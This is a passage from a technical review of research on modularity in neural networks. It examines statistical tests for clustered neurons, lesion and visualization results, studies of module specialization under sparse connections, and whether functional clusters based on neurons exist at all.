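Each subcluster now has a rank from 1 to 20 on each measure, where 1 means that it is more important or coherent than all 19 of its random counterparts. Hod and colleagues convert the rank r to a centred percentile, p = (r − 0.5)/20, which runs from 0.025 to 0.975. The Fisher statistic for a network with n subclusters is the mean negative logarithm of these percentiles:

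$$F=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

| Rank among 20 | Centred percentile p | Contribution, −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 3.69 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 2.59 |
| 5 | 0.225 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 0.475 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.975 | 0.03 |

If the clustering is no better than random, all 20 ranks are equally likely. The average contribution is then 0.98, so a Fisher statistic above 0.98 suggests specialization.

High ranks influence the statistic far more than low ones. If half of the subclusters rank first and half rank last, F is 1.86, almost twice the chance value. If only 27% rank first and the rest rank last, F is still 1.01. A high Fisher statistic therefore shows that some subclusters stand out, but most subclusters may still be less important or coherent than random sets.

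To get a p-value, Hod and colleagues multiply F by 2n and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. 2nF would follow this distribution if the percentiles were independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With 40 subclusters and F = 1.5, 2nF is 120 with 80 degrees of freedom, and p is about 0.003. With 10 subclusters, the same F gives p = 0.07.

The real percentiles can take only 20 values, so their chance average is 0.98 instead of 1, which makes the test slightly conservative. The assumption of independence is more doubtful. Subclusters in the same layer divide up a fixed set of neurons, so if one contains the most important neurons, the others can't. For this reason, extremely small p-values shouldn't be taken literally.

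Hod and colleagues trained five copies of each network except the ImageNet models, so they had five p-values to combine. They averaged these and used the Bates distribution to calculate how often five random numbers between 0 and 1 would have an average that low. An average of 0.2 gives a combined p-value of 1/120, or about 0.008.

They chose this method because one extreme result has limited influence on an average. If one network has a p-value of almost zero and the other four have p-values of 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.23. Using Fisher's method again could make the result highly significant because of that one network.

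The last step is to correct for the number of tests. The main results include 40 tests for lesions, covering five kinds of network, four ways of clustering and two measures, and another 40 for visualizations. If no clustering were better than random, about four of the 80 would still have p-values below 0.05.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, here to 5%. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position j where the p-value is at most 0.05j/m. That p-value and all smaller ones count as significant. The cut-off here was 0.025. Hod and colleagues note that the procedure relies on the tests being independent, but the same networks appear in many of the 80 tests.

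### The effect measure and its bias

The Fisher statistic uses only ranks, so it doesn't show how much more important or coherent the subclusters are. For this, Hod and colleagues average the following quantity over all subclusters:

$$e=\frac{2x}{x+m}$$

Here x is the measurement for a subcluster, such as its accuracy drop, and m is the mean for its 19 random counterparts. The result is between 0 and 2, and equals 1 when x = m. A value of 1.05 means that x is about 10% higher than m. A simple ratio x/m would be easier to read, but it is undefined when m is zero. If a lesion improves accuracy, which would make x negative, x is set to 0.

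The effect measure can disagree with the Fisher statistic. Suppose a network has ten subclusters, and removing a random set lowers accuracy by one percentage point on average. Removing any one of three subclusters lowers it by 3 points, so those three rank first. Removing any of the other seven has no effect, so they rank last. The Fisher statistic is 1.12, which is above chance, but the effect measure is only 0.45. Hod and colleagues count such a disagreement as a positive result if the Fisher statistic is significant, because the clustering has found some specialized subclusters even though the typical one isn't.

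In this example, though, the average accuracy drop is 0.9 points, just 10% below the random mean. An effect measure of 0.45 makes the difference look much larger because e rises more slowly as x increases. Raising x from m to 2m adds only 0.33 to e, while lowering it from m to 0 subtracts 1.

Hod and colleagues don't discuss this bias, but a short calculation shows how large it can be. Imagine subclusters that are no different from random sets on average, with x equal to 0 or 2m with equal probability. The mean of x is m, so an unbiased measure would give 1, but the mean of e is (0 + 1.33)/2, or 0.67. If x is 0.5m or 1.5m instead, the mean is 0.93. For small variations it is roughly 1 − s²/4, where s is the standard deviation of x divided by m. (Noise in m pulls the other way, but much more weakly, because m is an average over 19 sets.)

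The bias probably matters most for accuracy drops and class ranges, which can vary a lot between sets of neurons. A value somewhat below 1 on these measures may be no worse than chance, and a value above 1 is stronger evidence than it looks. For entropy, where a low value indicates coherence, the bias makes subclusters look more coherent than they are.

One could easily correct for this by also calculating e for each random subcluster, comparing it with the mean of the other 18. The effect measure would then have a proper chance value, as the Fisher statistic does (0.98).

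### What the random sets don't control for

A subcluster can score higher than its random counterparts without having a function of its own. Hod and colleagues consider redundancy as one possible reason. If several neurons have similar weights and activity, clustering will probably put them together, and the group will be coherent and perhaps important merely because it contains duplicates.

To investigate this, they compare clusters based on weights with clusters based on activity, which should collect more duplicates. They also train VGGs without dropout or L2 regularization, because both should encourage redundancy.

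A more serious problem is that random subclusters match the real ones in size and layer but not in total connection weight. Spectral clustering is designed to keep heavy edges inside clusters, so it may group the neurons in a layer that have the heaviest connections. If 16 of a layer's 256 neurons have much heavier connections than the rest and form a subcluster, a random set of 16 will contain only one of them on average. Removing the subcluster would probably do far more damage than removing a random set, even if its 16 neurons had unrelated functions.

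Other subclusters would then contain mostly weak neurons and rank near the bottom. Many first and last places would result, which gives a high Fisher statistic. In an extreme case, the clustering might only separate active neurons from those that are never active, and the Fisher statistic for importance could still approach 1.86.

Sorting neurons by strength is less likely to produce a high effect measure. If the damage from a lesion were the sum of the damage from each neuron, subclusters with strong neurons would be balanced by others with weak ones. Because every subcluster counts equally, the average could exceed 1 mainly if the strong neurons were in the smaller subclusters. But lesion damage doesn't have to add up this way, so an effect measure above 1 doesn't establish whether a cluster has a function of its own.

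A stricter control would also match weight, by replacing each neuron in a subcluster with a random neuron of similar degree from the same layer. This control would still be imperfect, because rescaling a ReLU neuron changes its degree and the n-cut without changing the network's output. In the small parallel network, rescaling neuron c by a factor of 10 raises its degree from 2.2 to 11.11, but removing c does the same damage as before. The visualization score does change, though, because c's value before the ReLU is ten times larger.

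Before matching the weights, researchers could remove this arbitrariness with the normalization that Filan describes for networks trained to be clusterable. For lesions, they could avoid using weights by removing each neuron on its own, then choosing random sets of neurons whose individual removal does similar damage. If removing a subcluster still did more damage than removing these sets, the individual effects of its neurons could not explain the difference, and it would be much more plausible that the neurons perform a sub-task together.

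## What did lesions and feature visualization find?

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers found that image classifiers contain more unusually important subclusters than chance would produce. They also found many subclusters that a single image can excite strongly, but hardly any that specialize in particular classes. In several networks, the typical subcluster was no more important than a random set of neurons.

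### A single network in 2020

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* reported the first lesions, which were exploratory. The researchers trained one MLP on Fashion-MNIST with dropout and pruning, divided it into ten clusters, and lesioned each of the 24 subclusters in its hidden layers. Fourteen of these lesions did more damage than any of 100 random lesions of the same size; by chance alone, usually none would. Nine subclusters also met the preprint's thresholds for size and accuracy drop, so the researchers classed them as important.

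| Layer | Cluster | Share of layer | Accuracy drop (points) | Mean drop for random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25% | 5.52 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1 | 12% | 1.05 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 3 | 25% | 18.70 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 5 | 32% | 10.24 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 2 | 46% | 3.50 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 2 | 53% | 4.33 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 8 | 23% | 1.27 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 2 | 41% | 2.79 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 9 | 16% | 1.36 | 0.19 |

Removing the quarter of the first layer shown in the third row did about fifty times as much damage as removing a random quarter. In the third layer, removing a random half of the neurons even improved accuracy slightly.

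Dropout probably explains part of this gap. It switched off a random half of the neurons at every training step, so the network learned to withstand the kind of damage that random lesions do. Training prepared it much less for losing a whole group of related neurons at once. A network trained without dropout might show a far smaller difference, but the researchers lesioned only this network.

They also lesioned the important subclusters in pairs to infer where the later ones get their information. By their rule, cluster 8 in layer 3 gets all its information from cluster 0 in layer 1, because cluster 8 is no longer important once cluster 0 is removed. But the same rule implies that cluster 8 gets all its information from cluster 3 in layer 1, and also that it gets all of it from cluster 5. These three source clusters have no neurons in common, so at least two of the inferences must be wrong.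 Perhaps cluster 8 combines signals from all three and is of little use if any of them is missing.

In another pair, lesioning cluster 2 in layer 3 lowered performance by 4.3 points and lesioning it in layer 4 lowered it by 2.8, but lesioning both lowered it by 24.2. The layer 4 lesion therefore did about 20 points of further damage when added to the layer 3 lesion. The layer 4 subcluster still counted as unimportant given the first lesion, because removing random neurons from layer 4 could then do as much harm. Apparently the damaged network could not lose many neurons of any kind without a large drop in performance. The researchers took the result as a sign that the parts of cluster 2 send information to each other, as one would expect of a well-connected cluster. They may be right, but a general loss of spare capacity would produce the same result.

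Lesions show that some modules matter, but the preprint states that it gives "almost no understanding of the specific function" of them.

### Importance in more networks

In 2021, Hod and colleagues repeated the lesions on five kinds of network and summarized the results with the Fisher statistic and the effect measure. The table shows their results for clustering the whole network at once, based on its weights. Each cell gives the Fisher statistic, with the effect measure in parentheses. An asterisk marks a Fisher statistic that is significantly above chance (0.98) after the correction for multiple tests. A dash means the paper gives no result.

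| Network | Accuracy drop | Visualization score | Class range | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 2.13* (1.12) | 1.32* (1.00) | 0.91 (0.70) | 0.92 (1.11) |
| Small CNN, MNIST | 1.29* (0.84) | 1.10 (1.00) | 0.84 (0.53) | 0.93 (1.03) |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50* (0.68) | 1.46* (0.87) | 2.12* (0.41) | 0.99 (1.12) |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54* (1.21) | 1.72* (1.04) | 0.49 (0.79) | 1.19 (1.00) |
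| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | 1.91* (1.06) | – | 1.03 (1.00) |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42* (0.93) | – | 1.13 (0.96) | – |

For entropy, unlike the other three measures, an effect measure below 1 is the favourable result.

The accuracy drops give the most consistent result. Across all four clustering methods, 19 of the 20 Fisher statistics are significant. The exception is the small CNN clustered by weights one layer at a time (p = 0.063).

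In VGG-16, the average subcluster is also more important than a random set. An effect measure of 1.21 means that lesioning a subcluster does, on average, at least 50% more damage than lesioning its random counterparts. (If every subcluster did exactly 1.5 times the random damage, the measure would be 1.2, and any variation between subclusters would lower it.) In the MLPs, lesioning a subcluster does at least 28% more damage on average. The description of these MLPs' training mentions neither dropout nor pruning. If neither was used, that may be why the difference is much smaller than in the 2020 network.

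In ResNet-18, by contrast, more subclusters rank near the top than chance can plausibly explain, with a clearly significant Fisher statistic of 1.42. But its effect measure is 0.93, and the other three ways of clustering it give 0.97 to 0.98. These values are no evidence that the typical subcluster is more important than a random set. They don't show that it's less important either, because the effect measure tends to fall below 1 when subclusters vary.

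Only five of the 20 effect measures for accuracy drops are more than two standard errors above 1, four for VGG-16 and one for the MLPs. The VGGs trained on CIFAR-10 have the lowest, 0.68. Either their subclusters are less important than random sets on average, or they vary so much that about half do no damage and the rest do twice as much as random sets.

Clustering could also produce a few very important subclusters among many unimportant ones if it merely separated neurons with heavy connections from those with light ones. The lesion results for ResNet-18 and the CIFAR-10 VGGs don't rule this out. The VGG-16 results are better evidence that clustering does more than this, because sorting neurons by connection strength is less likely to raise the average importance.

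### Coherent in features but not in classes

Visualization scores give evidence that the clusters are specialized in most networks. Of the 20 Fisher statistics, 15 are significant, including all eight for the two ImageNet VGGs. None of the four for the small CNNs is significant, and the lowest p-value among them is 0.08. Hod and colleagues write that they found evidence of specialization in each network through accuracy drops and visualization scores, but for the small CNNs only the accuracy drops provide it.

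The differences in score are often small. In the MLPs, the typical weight-based subcluster scores less than 1% higher than its random counterparts when the whole network is clustered, and about 5% higher when each layer is clustered separately. In VGG-16 and VGG-19, the difference is 9% to 22%. In the CIFAR-10 VGGs, network-wide weight-based clusters have a significant Fisher statistic (1.46) but an effect measure of 0.87, so one image excites the typical subcluster less strongly than it excites a random set.

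The class-based measures rarely favour the clusters. Two of the 20 Fisher statistics for class range are significant, as are four of the 20 for entropy. Three of those four are for MLPs, and in two of those three, the typical subcluster has almost the same entropy as random sets.

VGG-16 has the strongest result in the opposite direction. Its Fisher statistic for class range is 0.49, about half the chance value, and the other ways of clustering it give 0.56 to 0.70. Lesioning one of its subclusters does more damage than lesioning a random set but spreads the damage more evenly over the classes. One would normally expect a more harmful lesion to spread the damage less evenly. The range is a noisy measure with a thousand classes, but there is no sign in these figures of a group of neurons for dogs or for vehicles.

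The CIFAR-10 VGGs seem to be an exception, but their significant class-range statistic of 2.12 is hard to reconcile with their effect measure of only 0.41. A subcluster that ranks first has a larger range than the average random set, so it adds more than 1 to the sum used to calculate the effect measure. At most 41% of the subclusters can therefore have ranked first. Even if that many did, the rest would need slightly better ranks than chance while having almost no range. The mismatch is worse with eight clusters instead of 16 (1.94 and 0.27).

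Such numbers could arise if most random sets also have ranges near zero and a few have very large ones, so that a tiny range ranks well. They could also arise if many lesions have no effect and the calculation counts ties in the clusters' favour. The published description leaves out how ties are treated. In either case, the result is poor evidence that these networks have clusters for particular classes.

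Hod and colleagues conclude that subclusters tend to perform coherent sub-tasks, but not in a class-specific way. In his dissertation, Filan calls the lack of class-specific structure a "negative result". He sees it as somewhat in tension with the standard view that neurons learn high-level features a person would recognise, because some of those features should matter more for some classes than others. For example, "has wheels" should help with trucks and cars but not with frogs.

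There are less troubling explanations. Many sub-tasks in vision help with every class, such as finding edges, separating an object from its background, or allowing for poor lighting. Groups that did these jobs would be important and might be coherent, and lesioning them would harm all classes. The CNN graphs also leave out the final fully connected layers, which are closest to the class scores and a natural place to look for class-specific groups. And because each Fisher statistic pools subclusters from all layers, a few class-specific ones near the output could go unnoticed among many general ones. These last two points explain the MLP results less easily, because the MLPs have only four hidden layers and their graphs include all of them.

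Even a well-defined sub-task can be unrelated to class. Suppose one group of neurons reads the left digit in a network that adds two digits modulo 10. Knowing that this digit is a 7 leaves all ten answers equally likely, because the right digit could be anything. If the group stopped working, the network would do about equally badly on every class, so the class range would be close to zero. Both class-based measures would probably miss this clear case of specialization.

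### Left and right halves

Hod and colleagues looked for such groups in MLPs trained on this task, with side-by-side MNIST digits. They clustered the networks in all four ways and made a picture of each cluster's neurons in the first hidden layer.

The researchers made these pictures from correlations, not from the optimization behind the visualization scores. For each neuron, they calculated the rank correlation between its value before the ReLU and the brightness of each pixel across the test images, which gives a map of the pixels the neuron responds to. They then combined the maps within each subcluster. If two neurons responded to the same pixels in opposite directions, their maps would cancel out in a simple average. The researchers therefore went through the neurons 20 times, flipping the sign of any map that disagreed overall with the others, before taking the average.

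Almost all the resulting pictures show a preference for one side of the image. The researchers made the same kind of picture for random sets of first-layer neurons, four for each subcluster, and these show less preference for either side.

This is the most direct evidence in the 2021 paper that clusters match a sub-task known in advance, which the low n-cuts of networks trained on sums could not show. It also applies to clusters based on weights alone, so an analyst could in principle have found the split without running the network on any images.

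But the evidence covers only the first hidden layer, where the result is least surprising because the pixels are nodes in the weight graph too. If a neuron's large weights all connect it to pixels on the left, spectral clustering will tend to group it with those pixels and with other neurons connected to them. The pictures confirm that individual neurons respond mainly to one side and that clustering sorts them correctly, while a random set mixes the two kinds. They don't show that the separation continues in later layers, where the network has to recognise the digits.

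The researchers judged the pictures by eye, gave no statistic for the preference, and described the experiment as illustrative. They also reported no lesions for these networks. Lesioning all the left-sided clusters would have been informative, because the network's answers should then depend almost entirely on the right digit. Filan left the pictures out of the dissertation.

### Are weights as good a guide as activity?

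Hod and colleagues found no clear difference between clusters based on weights and clusters based on activity. This surprised them, because the weight-based method never runs the network and so has much less information to use. If they are right, the result is important for the original project of finding structure from the weights alone.

The claim is well supported for importance. Within the same network and scope (network-wide or one layer at a time), clustering by weights gives a higher Fisher statistic than clustering by activity in six of ten cases. The statistic is clearly higher for weights in the MLPs and VGG-16, and higher for activity in the small CNNs.

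On visualization scores, the two do about equally well in four of the five kinds of network, but activity does much better in the VGGs trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the Fisher statistics for those VGGs' visualization scores, with three different numbers of clusters.

| Clusters | Weights, network-wide | Weights, by layer | Activity, network-wide | Activity, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
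| 8 | 1.87 | 0.83 | 2.61 | 2.72 |
| 12 | 1.59 | 0.96 | 2.60 | 2.73 |
| 16 | 1.46 | 1.00 | 2.34 | 2.67 |

The lead of activity-based clusters over weight-based ones doesn't depend on the number of clusters or on a few high ranks. With 16 clusters, the effect measures for activity are 1.33 and 1.38, which means one image excites the typical subcluster about twice as strongly as it excites a random set. For weights, the measures are 0.87 and 1.01, so the layer-by-layer clusters based on weights do no better than chance on this measure.

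Clustering by activity has a built-in advantage here because it groups neurons whose values rise and fall together over real images (or move in opposite directions, since the correlations are squared). It's natural, then, that one image can drive all of them to large values. One could reasonably have expected activity to do better in every network, so I count the fact that weights do about as well in the ImageNet networks for more than their failure on CIFAR-10. The general statement that all methods give similar results is still wrong for one of the five kinds of network tested.

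### Could the clusters be groups of duplicates?

A subcluster of duplicate neurons could pass the tests for both importance and coherence without having an interesting function. It could pass the coherence test because one image will excite all the copies, and the importance test because lesioning the subcluster removes them all, while a random lesion will usually hit one copy at most. Hod and colleagues give two replies to this objection.

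Their first reply is that activity-based clusters, which should collect more duplicates, don't reliably do better than weight-based ones. This argument is fair for the ImageNet networks, but it fails for the CIFAR-10 VGGs, where activity-based clusters do much better. The objection is most plausible for those VGGs because the researchers trained them with dropout and L2 regularization. Both should encourage redundancy, dropout by favoring networks that keep spare copies and L2 by making each neuron draw on many neurons in the previous layer.

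For their second reply, the researchers ran a direct test on CIFAR-10 VGGs trained without dropout or L2 regularization. They report that these networks often show more importance and coherence than the regularized ones, which would count against the objection.

The published numbers can't support this. One table compares the two kinds of VGG on the lesion measures, and another on the visualization measures. The rows for the regularized networks differ between the tables, but the rows for the unregularized networks are identical, with the same eight Fisher statistics and the same eight effect measures and standard errors. Accuracy drops and visualization scores are on different scales and come from different experiments, so one set of rows must be a copy of the other. The 2024 dissertation has the same duplicated rows.

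The disputed numbers probably belong to the visualization experiment, and the lesion results for unregularized networks are probably missing. In the regularized VGGs, the effect measures have standard errors between 0.030 and 0.066 for accuracy drops and between 0.004 and 0.011 for visualization scores. In the disputed rows, the standard errors in the corresponding column are between 0.003 and 0.007, close to the visualization range. One value also appears as 1.0424 in the visualization table and 1.042 in the lesion table, so it may have been rounded after copying.

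If so, the comparison for visualization scores is as follows, again with the effect measures in parentheses.

| Clustering | With dropout and L2 | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, network-wide | 1.46 (0.87) | 1.27 (1.03) |
| Weights, by layer | 1.00 (1.01) | 0.94 (0.99) |
| Activity, network-wide | 2.34 (1.33) | 1.48 (1.03) |
| Activity, by layer | 2.67 (1.38) | 1.76 (1.05) |

All four Fisher statistics are lower in the unregularized networks, and the two for activity fall the most. The typical activity-based subcluster scored about twice as high as a random set in the regularized networks, but only 7 to 10% higher in the unregularized ones. This result is expected under the redundancy objection, and it suggests that duplicates account for much of the coherence of activity-based clusters on CIFAR-10 and much of their lead over weight-based ones.

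Duplicates don't necessarily explain everything. Three of the four unregularized Fisher statistics are well above 0.98, and the typical network-wide subcluster based on weights does slightly better without regularization than with it. The entropy results, if they are genuine too, are also slightly higher in three of the four cases. But the second reply was supposed to cover importance as well, and if the lesion results are missing, there is no evidence about importance. The researchers could settle this quickly by publishing the correct rows.

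### What the researchers claim

Casper and colleagues wrote in 2022 that image classifiers are "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". Filan wrote more cautiously in 2024 that clustering succeeds at finding important and coherent groups, although not all the groups it finds are important and coherent. Filan's description fits the effect measures much better, but "coherent" refers only to visualization scores and, in the CIFAR-10 networks, perhaps largely to duplicates.

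Hod and colleagues say they cannot be sure that importance and coherence are reliable proxies for sub-tasks that a person could understand, and that a group with both properties may still be of little use for understanding the network. The tests can only pick out groups that someone would then have to examine to find out what each one does.

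## Does separation in the weights imply separation of function?

The search for modules in the weights relies on an inference that can fail at every step. If little weight connects two groups of neurons, neither group can influence the other much. Each must then compute mostly on its own, so the two probably have different functions. Some researchers have tested this inference by controlling or measuring structure and function separately.

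### From weak connections to separate jobs

The first step fails when a few connections carry decisive information. Suppose a network sees two digits, and must name the first if both are odd or both are even, and the second otherwise. The neurons that recognise the first digit need only one fact about the second, whether it is even. One connection could carry that fact and would hardly affect the n-cut, but without it the network would pick the wrong digit half the time. Similarly, the bank's head office might ring every branch for ten seconds each morning to announce the day's mortgage rate. The call log would barely show it. (Because of rescaling, the size of a weight is an imperfect guide to its influence anyway.)

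Two groups of neurons may have the same function even if no connections run between them. If both groups receive the whole image, each may recognise both digits. A densely connected group may also have several functions, just as each branch of the bank does several jobs.

Parts of a network that do different jobs may also need to exchange a lot of information. *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* gives the example of working out what an object is and where it is. In a cluttered scene, knowing what to look for makes it easier to locate. In a network that does both jobs well, the connections between the two parts might be so strong that a clustering algorithm would put them in the same cluster.

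### Networks with two built-in modules

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested whether separation in the weights implies separation of function by fixing the structure before training. Their networks have two modules of 25 recurrent neurons, each densely connected inside. Only a fraction p of the 625 possible connections exists in each direction between the modules. In the task described above, each module receives a picture of one digit and produces its own answer, and the network uses the answer of the more confident module.

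Like Clune and colleagues, they measured structural modularity by Q, but with random networks that also keep each neuron's degree. For two equal modules, this gives

$$Q=\frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

The maximum of Q is 0.5, for modules with no connections between them. Q equals 0.5 minus the share of a module's connections that lead outside it, which makes it easier to compare with the n-cut.

| Connections in each direction | Share of possible connections (p) | Q | Share of a module's connections that leave it |
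|---|---|---|---|
| 625 | 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 125 | 20% | 0.33 | 17% |
| 69 | 11% | 0.40 | 10% |
| 6 | 1% | 0.49 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.498 | 0.2% |

Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways. In the first, they froze the trained network and trained a second network to identify one of the digits from the output of a single module. In the second, they trained a readout on both modules together, then masked one module and measured how much less accurately the readout identified each digit. In the third, they compared a module's internal states for pairs of inputs that share one digit. A module that responds only to the first digit should be in similar states whenever that digit is the same.

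Each method gives a score M(m, k) for how closely module m is linked to digit k. They rescaled it so that the chance level b becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1, then calculated

$$F^m=\bar M(m,0)-\bar M(m,1),\qquad F=\frac{|F^0-F^1|}{2}$$

F is 1 if each module is linked to a different digit and to nothing else, and 0 if both modules are equally linked to both digits. The efficient solution scores close to 1 on the first method. Suppose a module encodes its own digit perfectly, but only whether the other digit is even. The second network must then guess the other digit from five candidates, so it is right 20% of the time. With chance at 10%, this accuracy rescales to 0.11, and F is 0.89.

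The trained networks mostly didn't find this solution. Even with Q above 0.4, which Béna and Goodman describe as "deemed very modular", specialization was weak on all three measures. It rose steeply only as Q approached 0.5. The title of the 2021 preprint of this research, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, reflects how extreme the separation had to be for strong specialization.

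Some of that steepness comes from the scale. Q changes by only 0.1 between 69 connections and one, so the last fifth of the scale covers a wide range of bandwidths. Béna and Goodman also plotted specialization against p on a logarithmic axis, where the relationship is clearer, but there is no sharp threshold. The explanation seems to be that 69 connections can easily carry the roughly 3.3 bits needed to name a digit, even though the task needs only one bit. Accuracy also rose with p, so training would have favored using whatever connections were available.

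This result is a problem for inferring functions from the clusters of an image classifier. At Q = 0.4, only 10% of a module's connections leave it. In the MLPs that Filan and colleagues trained with dropout and pruning, 70% of a typical cluster's weight leaves it, and in ResNet-50 about a third does. The comparison is rough, because the MLP and ResNet-50 figures are for twelve clusters instead of two and measure weight instead of the number of connections. But if modules at Q = 0.4 barely specialize, much weaker separation can't be good evidence of separate functions on its own.

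The comparison has two limits. First, Q counts connections and ignores their weights. Training may have made a few connections between modules very strong, in which case the networks would be less separated by n-cut than by Q. Second, Béna and Goodman removed connections before training, so the network had to pass any useful information between modules through the ones that remained. In an ordinary network, training itself leaves the connections between clusters weak, perhaps because little information needs to pass between them. Weak connections would then be better evidence of separate functions than they are in this experiment. So separation doesn't imply specialization in general, but it could still be a useful sign of it in networks whose clusters were learned.

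### When do the modules specialize?

Béna and Goodman varied the data, the size of the modules and the architecture to test when separate modules take on separate functions. The modules didn't specialize if the two digits were often equal, because one digit could then often be inferred from the other. They specialized more when each module received letters from a different set, because learning to read one set then helps less with reading the other.

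Limited resources also encouraged specialization. The number of connections between modules mattered most when each module received only its own digit, while the number of neurons mattered most when both modules received both digits. In the second case, modules began to specialize once they were too small to recognize both digits alone. This fits the idea that a network divides up its work when it lacks the capacity to do everything twice. Large image classifiers have plenty of neurons, so this idea gives little reason to expect division of labour in them.

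Whether two modules count as having separate functions depends on how function is defined. In Béna and Goodman's networks where each module gave its own answer, one module often ended up making all the decisions while the other supplied information. The deciding module needed information about both digits, so it scored as unspecialized. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that deciding and supplying information are different jobs in the ordinary sense, but their measures only detect specialization by digit.

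Specialization also changed while a network was processing a single input. With a fixed pair of images and many connections, specialization dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate, then stayed level. With noisy images, which provided new information at every time step, it kept falling. When the digits appeared at different times, a module whose own digit had not yet appeared started to specialize in the other one.

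The image classifiers discussed earlier have no time steps, but their layers may play a similar role. A cluster that spans four layers could handle one half of the image in the first layer and both halves by the last. The left- and right-sided clusters that Hod and colleagues pictured were all in the first hidden layer.

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) likewise observes that separate modules in an architecture may never acquire meaningful roles, and makes groups of neurons compete for inputs instead.

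### Grouping neurons by cause and by effect

Béna and Goodman knew which two functions to look for. In most networks nobody knows this in advance, so researchers have to find the functional groups before comparing them with the structural ones. In *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* (2022), Richard Lange, David Rolnick and Konrad Kording tried to find functional groups by clustering neurons that are similar either in what drives them ("upstream") or in what they affect ("downstream"). They defined two measures of each kind of similarity.

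| Measure | Kind | Two neurons are similar if |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | upstream | their outputs rise and fall together over the test images |
| Input sensitivity | upstream | small changes to the same pixels affect both |
| Output sensitivity | downstream | small changes to either affect the same class scores |
| Loss Hessian | downstream | the effect on the loss of changing one depends on the other |

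All four ignore signs, so neurons that always move in opposite directions count as similar. The last measure follows a suggestion by the engineer Hod Lipson, that a part of a system is less modular the more its effect depends on elements outside it. It uses second derivatives of the loss, averaged over the images:

$$S_{ij}=\frac1K\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}\right|$$

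Each measure also has a normalized version, which stops a few highly variable neurons from dominating, so there are eight in total. For each one, the researchers looked for the clusters within a layer that maximize a version of Q. If $e_c$ is the share of all similarity that lies inside cluster c, and $a_c$ is the share that involves its neurons at one end, then

$$Q=\sum_c\left(e_c-a_c^2\right)$$

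For the main experiment, Lange and colleagues trained 270 MLPs on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They used 30 settings of L1 regularization, L2 regularization and dropout, with nine networks per setting. They discarded 21 networks that classified fewer than 80% of unseen images correctly. In later experiments, they added wider and deeper networks.

Lange and colleagues had written down four predictions, and all four were at least partly wrong. They expected dropout to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons, but it raised Q more than either other kind of regularization did, most clearly on the upstream measures. The number of clusters hardly changed, so the increase came from greater similarity within clusters. They concluded that dropout turns the neurons of a cluster into near-copies of each other, which they say has little to do with what people normally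 mean by a module. The effect was still present in the wider networks, but much weaker.

They also suggest that copying may help explain why dropout makes weight graphs more clusterable, which is one of the most reliable findings about clusterability in MLPs. This is plausible, since spectral clustering tends to put duplicates together.

The fourth prediction was that all eight measures would give broadly similar results. To check whether they at least grouped the same neurons together, the researchers compared the clusters that different measures found in the same layer of the same network. The upstream measures mostly agreed with each other, and so did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with one another. The same was true in wider and deeper networks.

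Many different clusterings might have almost the same Q, so the best clusterings for two measures could differ by chance, which would make agreement low. After a reviewer raised this, Lange and colleagues ran a second test, in which they took the clusters that were best for one measure and scored them on another. The overall pattern was the same.

Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, so it probably comes more from the measures themselves than from anything the networks learned. The upstream measures agreed with each other only in networks trained with fairly strong regularization. Training slightly increased the agreement between the two families of measures.

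### Is there one true set of functional clusters?

The families can disagree. Suppose neurons A and B both respond to a vertical stroke, but A affects only the score for 1 and B only the score for 4. Neuron C responds to a crossbar and also affects only the score for 4. Grouping by cause puts A with B, while grouping by effect puts B with C. Both groupings are correct, and neither is more functional than the other.

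A network may therefore have no single set of functional clusters. Researchers need the upstream clusters to learn which image features a group of neurons detects, and the downstream clusters to predict what will go wrong if the group fails. The weight graph mixes the two, because a neuron's edges include both its inputs and its outputs, so clusters found in that graph could match neither set very well.

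This may help explain the results of Hod and colleagues. In most networks, the clusters did better than random sets on the visualization score, an upstream measure, but no better on the class-based measures, which are downstream. That is roughly what one would expect if shared causes don't lead to shared effects.

MNIST may have no modular solution for a network to find, so the disagreement doesn't show that networks have no natural parts. Lange and colleagues make this point about MNIST, and they think the two families might align better in larger networks with more structured tasks. The task with two digits side by side would be a good test. Neurons that read the left digit should share both their causes and their role in the final sum, so a network with real modules for the left and right digits should show much better agreement.

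### Are neurons the wrong parts?

All the methods so far sort neurons into groups. But a network may represent a feature by a pattern across many neurons, in which case every way of grouping the neurons splits that pattern between groups.

A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs is enough to show the problem. The inputs u and v are between 0 and 1, and the network has to copy u to the first output and v to the second. These are two completely separate jobs. The obvious solution gives each job its own hidden neuron, and its weight graph falls into two unconnected pieces. But the network could also use

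$$h_1=u+v,\qquad h_2=u-v+1$$

$$y_1=\tfrac12h_1+\tfrac12h_2-\tfrac12=u,\qquad y_2=\tfrac12h_1-\tfrac12h_2+\tfrac12=v$$

Neither hidden neuron is ever negative, so the ReLU changes nothing, and the outputs are exactly right. Both inputs now connect equally strongly to both hidden neurons, which connect equally strongly to both outputs. The best n-cut for two clusters is 1, the value expected if connections were unrelated to the clusters. Lesioning either hidden neuron ruins both outputs. The network therefore has no modules by any test on neurons, but the two separate paths are still visible in the sum and difference of the hidden neurons' activations.

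Networks can also represent more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. Some neurons must then help represent several features, so grouping whole neurons cannot separate those features.

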